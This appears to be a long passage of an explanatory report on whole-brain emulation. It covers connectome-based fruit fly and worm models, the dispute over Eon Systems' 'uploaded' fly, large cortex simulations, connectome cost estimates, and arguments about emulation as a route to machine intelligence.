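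The model tends to make mistakes on circuits that work by lifting inhibition. For example, a cell type called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but does nothing in the model. Phantom probably inhibits a neuron that itself inhibits the feeding circuit. This would release the circuit in a living brain, where neurons are always somewhat active, but it has no effect in the model because the neuron starts out silent. The model's accuracy depends less on the strength of a synapse, the one constant that the researchers tuned. With the sensory input adjusted to compensate, the model was still right 88 percent of the time when they raised that strength by 30 percent, and 85 percent of the time when they lowered it by 30 percent.

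### Training a model of the fly's eye

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same constants. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) let the constants vary and found them by training the model on a task. The model covered the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

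This was manageable because the fly's eye is so repetitive. It has some 700 to 900 units, each with much the same small circuit behind it. The researchers combined several partial wiring maps into a single standard circuit and tiled it 721 times. They also assumed that cells of the same type have the same properties. The network then had only 734 unknown values: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

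The researchers trained the network on video clips to detect the direction of motion. A small decoder read the direction from the network's activity, but only from one instant at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the modeled neurons had to make that comparison. The researchers then checked the trained network's activity against measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training.

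The network's predictions agreed well with what biologists know about these neurons. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and biologists know the preference of 32 of the modeled types. The researchers trained 50 copies of the network, which ended up with different constants, and focused on the ten that performed the task best. The median prediction was correct for all 32 types, and the single best network was correct for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, detect direction and that the cells feeding into them do not.

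Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how much the predictions depended on the wiring and how much on the training. Networks with the right wiring but random constants still predicted the preferences for light and dark well, but predicted sensitivity to direction poorly. Networks given only a list of which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, did badly even after training. Accurate predictions needed both the detailed wiring and training on a task, and few parts of a brain have a task as clear as motion detection.

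### The Eon fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the startup Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks toward slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on, and eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

A few days later Eon Systems published a much more cautious technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the fly as a work in progress that combines components other people had already published, and never calls it an upload. The brain is the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu was one of the five people who built the demonstration. Eon gives the model's size as about 140,000 neurons, although the 2024 paper modeled 127,400. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published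 virtual fly with 87 joints that runs in MuJoCo.

The simulated brain and body take turns in steps of 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, such as taste neurons when there is sugar on the legs, or touch neurons when there is dust on the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. The software converts the firing of a few output neurons into simple commands, and the body carries these out for the next 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses. The company concedes that an exchange every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviors. A signal in the brain model takes 1.8 milliseconds to cross a synapse, so it could cross up to eight synapses before the body could respond.

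A fly's brain controls its legs and wings through more than 1,000 descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's software reads only a handful of them. Two types called DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and another type starts grooming. MN9, the proboscis motor neuron, signals feeding. The company chose by hand how strongly each neuron's firing should affect the body, and describes such choices as somewhat arbitrary.

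Separate controllers, not these neurons, work out how the leg joints should move. The controllers were trained to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which you can use to predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable defense of the method, but in making it Eon concedes that the model leaves out the fly's "engine". The nerve cord is missing, so the virtual fly has no neurons that could produce a walking rhythm.

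Vision contributed even less. Eon ran the model by Lappalainen and colleagues on what the virtual fly saw and fed the output into the brain model. Eon calls the resulting activity somewhat "decorative" because it did not substantially influence the fly's behavior. The embodied fly did not yet have an escape response to approaching objects, although the brain model has the relevant neurons.

The brain model therefore controlled when the fly turned, sped up, groomed or ate, and other software did the rest. Shiu and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that the model can link sugar to feeding and touch to grooming. The demonstration used those links to control a body, but it added little evidence that they are correct.

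### The dispute over the "upload"

Critics objected mainly to how Eon's leaders had presented the work. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls the result a clever integration of earlier work but argues that the ready-made body hides the brain model's failures, so that even a random number generator's output might look like a fly's behavior. It also points out that the glowing neurons in the video belong to the visual model. By Eon's own account, that model's activity hardly affected what the fly did.

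Carboncopies overstates its case in places. It calls the movements "hard-coded", but Eon's controllers learned them by imitation. Its random generator is a thought experiment. The main argument doesn't depend on these details, though, and a later experiment supports it. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues at the University of Washington attached a model based on the worm's connectome to the body of a fly. Sensory signals from the fly's body went into the worm network, and a second, artificial network learned to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements. The combined model walked very realistically, even though a worm's brain contains nothing about how to use legs.

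The journal's reviewers judged the evidence solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. The experiment shows that realistic walking is no evidence of a realistic brain when a trained network connects the brain model to the body. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model did nothing, because Eon chose its links by hand and didn't train them.

The same doubt applies to models that learn to use the connectome itself. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes FlyGM, a controller whose network has the shape of the fly's connectome and whose values come from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. The researchers found that this network learned to move a virtual fly faster and more accurately than the alternatives they tried. Such a comparison is more informative than watching one fly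 walk, but training can make a network useful in ways unrelated to how the animal uses it.

A stronger objection to the word "upload" is that the model does not reproduce an individual fly. Carboncopies asks whether the copy has the memories of one particular fly, whether its internal compass works like a living fly's, and whether its state changes as a fly's does. Eon concedes that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A living fly responds to sugar differently when it is hungry than when it is full, but this model always responds the same way. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the Eon fly is not even a species-generic emulation, let alone an individual one.

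### Adding the nerve cord

Two new maps have since included the nerve cord, which Eon's fly lacked. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the team found that local circuits near the body parts involved often control behavior, and that the brain has no single command center. If so, a model of the brain alone could not have produced much of the fly's movement, however accurate the model.

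*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* in September, maps the entire brain and nerve cord of one male fly. Its preprint gives the total as 166,691 neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human work at the equivalent of 44 years, even with AI doing much of the tracing.

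The *Cell* paper compares a complete brain from each sex. It reports 8,069 cell types that are the same in both sexes, 138 that differ, 289 that only males have and 71 that only females have. About 5 percent of the male brain's cell types are therefore absent or different in females. The differences are concentrated in the higher brain centers, while the neurons for sensing and moving are mostly alike. A model of feeding or walking could probably use either map, but a model of courtship would need the map for the sex it simulates.

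The male fly connectome is public, and within days of its release hobbyists were connecting it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most had no full loop from sensation to movement. In some, a flexible trained program produced the behaviour and the connectome was irrelevant. He wrote that running such a loop through an intact connectome was still a research problem.

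A month later, the preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reported a partial solution. The researchers built a spiking network of 172,433 neurons from the female map, keeping Shiu and colleagues' constants and training nothing. They then placed the network in the NeuroMechFly body and had it search for odor sources among walls.

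They also ran the control that Eon's account lacks, by putting a scrambled brain in the same body. In the scrambled version, each neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, explored nine arenas with 32 odor sources in total:

| What controlled the body | Share of odor sources reached |
|---|---|
| The measured wiring | 95% |
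| The scrambled wiring | 18% |
| The measured wiring without the mushroom body, a center for smell and learning | 11% |
| A random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The intact fly's leg commands, replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The scrambled brain did not navigate nearly as well as the one with the real wiring, so the navigation depends on that wiring and not on the body alone. Carboncopies had suspected that the body alone explained what Eon's fly did. The replay shows that the navigation also depends on feedback from the senses.

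The walking is less convincing. A fixed rule converts the firing of the leg motor neurons into steps, and part of the steering comes directly from neurons in the brain that signal whether an odor is attractive. Activating the neuron DNa02 on one side turns a living fly toward that side, but in the model the resulting extra activity in the leg neurons would turn the fly away.

The researchers tested 15 pathways in the brain model without the body. Biologists already know what these pathways do, and the researchers set the success criteria beforehand. Seven passed in full, including the ones for sugar and bitter tastes. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input. One failure was the escape jump. The neuron that triggers it makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump motor neuron, and in the model the signal didn't get through. In a living fly, gap junctions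 also connect the two cells, but the wiring map doesn't include them. When the researchers added this electrical link by hand, the pathway worked.

The model's sense of smell failed in a different way. In a real fly, an odor activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odors in the mushroom body. In the model, each of two test odors activated 68 percent of them, largely the same ones, so the network could hardly tell the odors apart. The activity also continued after the odor had gone. The researchers got a realistic pattern only when they cut one class of synapses to 15 percent of the strength estimated from synapse counts. With that correction and a rule that lets dopamine weaken certain synapses, the simulated fly could learn to avoid an odor it had previously approached.

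Janelia, a research campus in Virginia that helped produce the male map, is trying to improve the connection between the nerve cord and the body. Mason McGill, a Janelia researcher and co-author of the visual model, presented the work at the Society for Neuroscience's meeting in Washington in November 2026. 许 reports that the team reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and connected each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract. They also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals.

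When the team prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of descending neurons fired in patterns similar to those in living flies making the same turns. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. The team has therefore checked the model's neural activity as well as its gait, and it took the links between neurons and muscles from anatomy. Tuthill and his colleagues ask for this kind of grounding. But machine learning still supplies part of the model, and the team has not yet released the model or put it through peer review. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much of the behavior comes from the wiring and how much from the training.

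### Which models count as emulations?

Zanichelli and colleagues' five minimum criteria give a common standard for these models, though applying them takes some judgment.

| Model | At least 90% of neurons | Accurate connectome | Diverse cell types | At least point neurons | Timescale of spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm's network | Yes | Yes | Limited | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues' worm | No, 136 of 302 | Yes, for those neurons | Yes | Yes, with many compartments | Yes |
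| Shiu and colleagues, also used by Eon Systems | Yes, about 91% | Yes | Excitatory or inhibitory only | Yes | Yes |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | No, part of the visual system | Yes, as a standard circuit | Yes, 64 types | One compartment, no spikes | No spikes to time |
| Minnick and colleagues | Yes, with the nerve cord | Yes | Excitatory or inhibitory only | Yes | Yes |
| Janelia's embodied fly | Not yet reported | Yes | Not yet reported | Not yet reported | Not yet reported |

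Whether the Shiu, Eon and Minnick models contain a minimal brain emulation depends on what the criterion requires of cell types. If sorting neurons into excitatory and inhibitory is enough, all three have one at their core, and Eon was justified in using the word "emulation", though not "upload". None of them qualifies if the cells must also behave differently from one another, because every neuron in these models has the same constants.

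## What stands between a fly and a mouse, a monkey or a human?

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has more than 1,000 times as many as a mouse. Supercomputers can already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. But researchers have mapped and recorded only a tiny part of any mammal's brain.

Most entries in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The macaque's neuron count comes from a 2007 study by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues.

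| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons | Most complete running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, from about ten animals | About half of all neurons | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second | Single circuits only |
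| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, with nerve cord, for both sexes | Upper third of the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons, or 1.4% | Whole cortex, with estimated wiring |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | Small samples of cortex | Well under 0.1% | Patches of 32 visual areas, with 4.1 million neurons |
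| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter of cortex, under 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 neurons from one probe | 86 billion neurons, with estimated wiring |

The zebrafish larva is the only vertebrate in the table whose whole brain is within reach of current methods. Its brain is transparent, so microscopes can follow most of its neurons at once. One team modeled about 3,000 brainstem neurons that help control the eyes, using wiring traced in a single fish. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

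The fish recorded for the ZAPBench benchmark should allow a much larger test. Researchers recorded its brain activity for two hours, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year.

### Modeling small pieces of cortex

In 2015 the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland published a digital reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimeter of rat cortex. Nobody had mapped the wiring of that tissue, so the project inferred it with software. The software filled a virtual block with realistically shaped neurons at the densities found in real tissue. It put connections where the neurons' branches came close together, then removed many of them to match the synapse density measured in experiments. A 2024 version used this approach for 4.2 million neurons.

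Each neuron had many compartments and several kinds of ion channel, which made it far more detailed than any in the whole-brain fly models. But the connections between neurons were plausible guesses. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected in 2021 that the result was realistic only in a statistical sense. Some of the tests also didn't suit the brain region being modelled. The 2024 model represents a part of the rat's touch cortex outside the main whisker area, but the team tested it with simulated whisker movements.

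In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of mouse visual cortex with 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones so that the detailed cells would not sit at an artificial edge. The researchers adjusted the connections until the neurons fired much as they do in living mice. In 2023 another study found that the pattern of electrical currents across the model's layers didn't match recordings. Improving the match required changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas, so the original model had produced realistic firing with partly wrong connections.

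The MICrONS consortium measured the connections directly. Its researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. They then imaged a cubic millimeter of the same tissue with electron microscopes. The images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) and show about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

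MICrONS is the best combined record of wiring and activity in a mammalian brain, but its wiring map is far from finished. By January 2025 people had proofread the axons of just over 1,700 neurons, or 1.4 percent of the total. Every axon that enters or leaves the block of tissue is also cut off at its edge, so many of the neurons' inputs have no known source.

The "digital twin" that accompanies this work is the network by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to films. One part of the network computes what reaches the mouse's retina from where its pupil is pointing. Another tracks behavior, such as running speed. A shared core processes both, and a final part converts the core's activity into a prediction for each neuron.

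The researchers trained the core on data from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the outer parts to a new mouse, which gave better predictions than training a whole network on that mouse alone. The twin is useful because researchers can show it any number of new images and compare its neurons' responses with the wiring in the MICrONS map. But it wasn't built from that wiring, so the name "twin" is misleading.

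### Simulating a whole cortex

In November 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to SciTechDaily, the simulation has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It represents the branches of individual neurons and the electrical signals that pass along them. Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who worked on it, called it a technical milestone that showed much larger models were achievable.

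The simulation of the mouse cortex doesn't meet the criteria for a whole-brain emulation. The cortex holds only about one in seven of a mouse's neurons. About 52 million of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The team also had no connectome for the cortex, so it relied on databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions.

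The size of the network wasn't new either. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the platform behind the Fudan simulation, lists several earlier networks as large or larger. An IBM simulator called C2 had already run a mouse-sized cortex with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron, or about 50 billion synapses. That is nearly twice as many as the Fugaku model has, though C2's neurons were much simpler. A later C2 network had 1.6 billion neurons, to match a cat's cortex.

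Networks of this size have usually run far slower than real time. A 2012 simulation of 20 million neurons took up to four minutes to compute one second of activity. Tadashi Yamazaki, who also worked on the Fugaku model, led a simulation of a human-sized cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which ran 578 times slower than real time. The Fudan network ran 120 times slower than real time, so its five minutes of simulated activity took about ten hours.

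Feng, Lyu and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *CerebroSim* simulating 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The synapse count is about twice the Fudan network's 47.8 trillion and at the low end of estimates for a human brain. Like the Fudan team, they worked out the wiring from MRI scans.

### The JUPITER network

Markus Diesmann's group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany wants to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on the supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the group has shown that JUPITER could run such a network, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections.

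The group's own technical paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), claims less. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and it ran on another supercomputer, Leonardo in Italy. To find out what larger machines could handle, they had four processors each build only its own share of a much bigger network. These trials measured memory use and setup time, but no neurons fired. The JUPITER figure is an extrapolation to a network with 87 times as many neurons as the largest one they ran.

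This network has random wiring. It has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons, and any neuron can connect to any other. Each neuron receives 11,250 connections. The network has nothing like the layers or regions of a human cortex, so it resembles a cortex only in size and in a few statistics.

Golosio and colleagues also ran a more anatomical model, based on 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision. The model represents each area by a one-square-millimeter patch and has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. It ran about 15 times slower than real time in a state meant to resemble that of a lightly anesthetized monkey at rest.

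### Why size is not enough

Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex objects that a simulation the size of a brain is not a simulation of the brain. Tangermann quotes him as adding, "We can't actually build brains."

An emulation needs the brain's actual wiring, which MRI cannot show. The cubic millimeter of human cortex that researchers have imaged with electron microscopes contains about 150 million synapses. An MRI scan with one-cubic-millimeter voxels would record only a few numbers for all of those synapses.

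CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating synapses from a formula when they're needed to transmit a spike, instead of storing every one. This works only because a program invented the synapses, which shows how little the wiring in such a model has to do with any real brain. Nobody has a formula for the synapses in a real brain, so a computer would have to store a measured connectome.

The fly models show how much the real wiring matters. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly navigated far worse after they scrambled its connections. A random network like Jülich's is closer to the scrambled fly than to the intact one.

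Diesmann argues that large simulations matter because large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones. This is plausible because a neuron in a small block of cortex receives many of its inputs from outside the block. Modelers have to replace those inputs with something artificial, such as the random noise the Blue Brain team used. A full-sized network can generate them itself, so it may show patterns of activity that a small one cannot. This makes large simulations worth running, but it doesn't answer Nowotny, because a network can be the right size and still have the wrong connections.

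Modelers also can't model a monkey's brain by scaling up a model of a mouse's. A 2020 comparison cited by Zanichelli and colleagues found that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than equivalent neurons in mice.

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating a mouse brain, but there is no mouse connectome (a map of the connections between neurons) to load into a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating all 70 million neurons in simplified form would take one or two terabytes of memory. Four to seven leading graphics processors (GPUs), with 288 gigabytes each, could hold the whole network, although moving spikes between them quickly enough would be harder.

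### What would a mouse connectome cost?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of what it would take to map the connections in a mouse brain. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Paying people to proofread the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

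Schons now thinks that researchers could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The Wellcome estimate is roughly 70 to 210 times higher. His figure works out at about $1.40 per neuron, whereas recent zebrafish projects have cost around $100. Proofreading accounts for over 95 percent of the Wellcome estimate, so most of the savings have to come from there. Schons bases his figure on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and automated proofreading.

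Expansion microscopy can now enlarge brain tissue about twentyfold. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which researchers expanded a piece of mouse cortex about sixteenfold and imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace all the neurons. A mouse brain is about 450 cubic millimeters, so one microscope working at that speed would need more than 300 years to image it. Finishing in five years would take nearly 70 microscopes, which would require a large facility, but not an unreasonably large one.

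Protein barcodes make it easier to tell neurons apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organization, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, then stains the proteins with colored antibodies. If the tracing software loses an axon, it can look for the same combination farther on, even across a gap of tenths of a millimeter. In a test on mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single color did. The test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter. Eighteen proteins allow about 262,000 combinations, so many of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share a combination. The method relies on neighboring neurons having different combinations.

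The third technique is PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research that traces neurons and checks the results. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour, so a mouse brain would take about 6.7 million hours. If computers can do this work unattended, many of them can work in parallel and finish quickly. But if each of those hours requires a person, $100 million would pay only about $15 an hour and leave nothing for imaging.

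The $100 million figure therefore depends on all three techniques working together on a volume tens of thousands of times larger than the barcode test. It may prove right, given how far the cost per neuron has already fallen, but current projects still cost much more. A Harvard-led team received $33 million to map 10 cubic millimeters of mouse hippocampus, and at that rate a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.5 billion. Changes in US government funding in early 2025 seem to have disrupted that project, although the technical work appears to be continuing.

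For primates, just storing the images would be a major project. At a resolution of 10 nanometers, images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a thousand petabytes), those of a macaque brain 208 exabytes, and those of a human brain between 2,000 and 2,800 exabytes. Compression could reduce these figures by a factor of up to 128, but a human brain would still need at least 15 exabytes.

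### Why small animals come first

Modelers with a complete mouse connectome would still lack most of the recordings they need. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a mouse's brain. Electrodes reach deeper but sample far fewer cells. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable technology to record all of a mouse's neurons at once.

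The limits on recording brain activity are stricter in humans. Researchers cannot ethically engineer people's neurons to glow, so they rely on electrodes, mostly in patients who need brain surgery anyway. In one study, surgeons inserted a probe that recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

Modelers of mammals will therefore have to work out how most neurons behave from their wiring and their molecules. Nobody can yet do this reliably, even in the worm, where anatomy predicted the measured signals poorly. Zanichelli and colleagues propose solving the problem first in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity and check one against the other, and then applying what they learn to the mouse. If they are right, a faithful mouse emulation depends on research in these smaller animals.

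The expected costs follow the same order. In a summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They estimate $1 billion or more for a mouse, though they think a first mouse connectome might cost only about a tenth of that. For a human, they suggest it would take more than $10 billion and an international coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

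### When might emulations arrive?

According to the same summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could arrive within the decade. In May 2026, an Allen Institute article by Ed Muir put emulation of the fruit fly and zebrafish three to eight years away, between 2029 and 2034, and human emulation a few decades away. Schons also expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, and finds it plausible that readers of his essay will live to see it.

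These forecasts agree, but they don't come from independent sources. Schons led the 2025 report, Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote it, and the Allen Institute's article is about it. Schons, Arkhipov and the institute all work in the field and would benefit from more funding for it. Earlier plans for simulating the human brain have disappointed. Tangermann writes that the Human Brain Project, a large European program, largely failed despite considerable government funding.

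None of the three sources gives a date for a mouse emulation. Schons's five-year estimate covers only the connectome, so even a fully funded project that began in 2027 would produce a map around 2032 and a working emulation later. The sources give no date for a macaque emulation either. A macaque's brain is about 200 times the volume of a mouse's, and experiments on monkeys face stricter ethical limits.

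Insects and fish are therefore likely to be emulated first, then rodents, and primates years or decades later. The early emulations could be numerous, since a single GPU can already simulate an insect-sized nervous system. If people wait until a primate has been emulated to ask whether emulations matter morally, laboratories may already have been running emulated flies, fish and mice for many years.

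## Is copying a brain still a plausible route to machine intelligence?

Biologists build worm and fly models mainly to study worms and flies. Interest in human emulation also comes from some philosophers and economists who thought it might produce the first machine as intelligent as a person, because copying a brain looked easier than designing one.

### The argument from emulation

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out the reasoning in steps. He uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.

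1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be AI.
4. Therefore there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using this ability.

"Before long" means within centuries. The things that might stop people include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws, and every organ of the body seems to be one. For software to copy the brain, a computer must also be able to calculate what those laws produce. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that an idealized general-purpose computer can compute anything a physical system can compute. Roger Penrose disagrees because he thinks human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could build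 a device that uses the same processes. Such a device could be an intelligent machine, but it would not be a whole-brain emulation because it would not be a computer model. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach could still work if something in the brain were uncomputable, but only if it made no functional difference to behavior.

The second step holds in principle if a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes to any precision. But no foreseeable computer could track every atom in a brain, so in practice an emulation has to leave out the finest details and still work. Nobody has managed this even for a worm's whole nervous system. The step is still plausible over centuries, but much less so over the next 20 years, which is the period that matters if emulation is to arrive before other kinds of AI.

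Chalmers makes the third step nearly true by definition. He counts a copy as an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's approximate patterns of behavior, and for this argument he measures intelligence by behavior alone. John Searle and Ned Block object that such a copy might have no mind, but the argument doesn't depend on the copy being conscious. The copy must still behave like a person for long enough, though. A model whose synapses never changed might talk sensibly for a minute and then be unable to remember the conversation, so it would fall short of average human intelligence.

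### Does copying need less understanding than design?

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson made an early case for brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence. He compared it to porting software, or moving it to a new kind of computer. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as they know the programming language. In a brain, the "language" is the behavior of small parts such as synapses and cells. Hanson thought computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone could write software as good as the brain's, in which case emulation would come first.

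Sandberg and Bostrom similarly distinguish knowing why a piece of cortex is organized as it is from knowing what that organization is and how it responds to signals. Emulation mostly needs the second kind of knowledge. Suppose rhythmic firing helps the brain bind several features into one concept. An accurate model would produce the rhythm even if its builders knew nothing about it.

Shiu and colleagues' fly model partly supports this, since it predicted feeding responses without being given a theory of feeding. But Minnick and colleagues could spot and correct their fly's faulty sense of smell only because they already knew how many neurons an odor should activate. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation needs some understanding of this kind, both to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

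Learning is a bigger problem for Hanson's analogy, because nobody fully knows the "language" in which brains change themselves. Small chemical differences matter a lot. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and so does lack of sleep. If an emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, it might seem normal at first and then drift, as someone might after months on a drug. Researchers can't watch one synapse at full resolution for a week, because the methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue.

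Researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at different times and see what changed. A million such measurements might cost around $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. It is unclear how many measurements they would need. Copying a brain probably still requires less understanding than designing a mind by hand, but it requires more than porting a program does.

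### What would a human emulation add?

In Hanson's account, the economic effects come mostly from copying. He imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. She may agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and the copy can start work at once because it already has her training. While wages are high enough, it even makes sense for copies to borrow the money for their own hardware. More copies follow, until wages for contract lawyers fall to near the lowest that any one emulated lawyer will accept. This would happen even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves, because a few willing ones are enough.

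In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson extends the reasoning to economic growth. The world economy has lately doubled about every 15 years. Factories can make machines quickly, but nobody can make skilled workers quickly, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If factories could also make workers, as emulations, Hanson thinks the economy might double in a month or even a week. Most humans would have to stop working, and those with investments would live comfortably on them. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that emulations might become cheap enough for this within a century.

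Emulations might also think faster than people. In 1994 Hanson imagined emulations running about 260 times faster than a human on nanomechanical computers, which don't yet exist. Emulations on current hardware would be far slower. A detailed emulation might update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all its processors have to finish one update before they start the next. With 20,000 of today's AI processors, the neuron calculations alone would take about 11 microseconds per update. That is too slow for ten times human speed, which allows only 10 microseconds per update, so about five times human speed is a more realistic limit. At 260 times, each update would have to finish in less than 0.4 microseconds.

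Editing is the least certain advantage. An emulated person would be a file, which someone could change to improve the person's memory or concentration. But if the builders copied the brain without understanding it, they wouldn't know what to change. For this reason, Hanson expected early uploads to have much the same motives and abilities as other people.

Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson greatly overstates the difference between his scenario and one with AI in general. The objection seems right about wages and growth, because any software that could do a lawyer's job and copy itself cheaply would affect them similarly, whether or not it came from a lawyer's brain.

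### What would a fly or a mouse add?

Chalmers's argument concerns human brains. Even a perfect emulation of a fly would be only as intelligent as a fly, and it would mainly show whether the method works. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation responds as the animal learned to. Success would show that a scan can capture an individual's memories and that the modelers interpreted the scan correctly. No current fly model comes close to passing this test. Emulating a mouse would show that the method also works on a mammal's brain, and emulating larger mammals would show how well an individual's character survives.

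Small emulations could also have uses beyond experiments and drug tests. Schons hopes that researchers will use emulations to learn how evolution solved computational problems and apply the solutions elsewhere. A mouse emulation may be more useful to AI developers than a fly emulation, because a mouse has a cortex. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if programmers could run the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently, they might have a general learning system without emulating a whole brain.

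Animal emulations might not give much warning of human ones. If computing power were the last obstacle, people would see emulations of steadily larger animals and have time to prepare. If the last obstacle were interpreting scans or modeling neurons, enough computing power would already exist, and researchers could go from simple animals to complex ones quite suddenly. The second case looks closer to the present, since supercomputers can already run human-sized networks. But scanning a human brain would be such a large physical project that it would be hard to do quickly or in secret.

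### How does emulation compare with AI today?

AI developers train large artificial networks on text and other data instead of copying a particular brain. Saad (2025) calls leading companies' progress toward general AI impressive and progress toward detailed human emulation modest, and thinks such emulation may take decades, if it is feasible at all.

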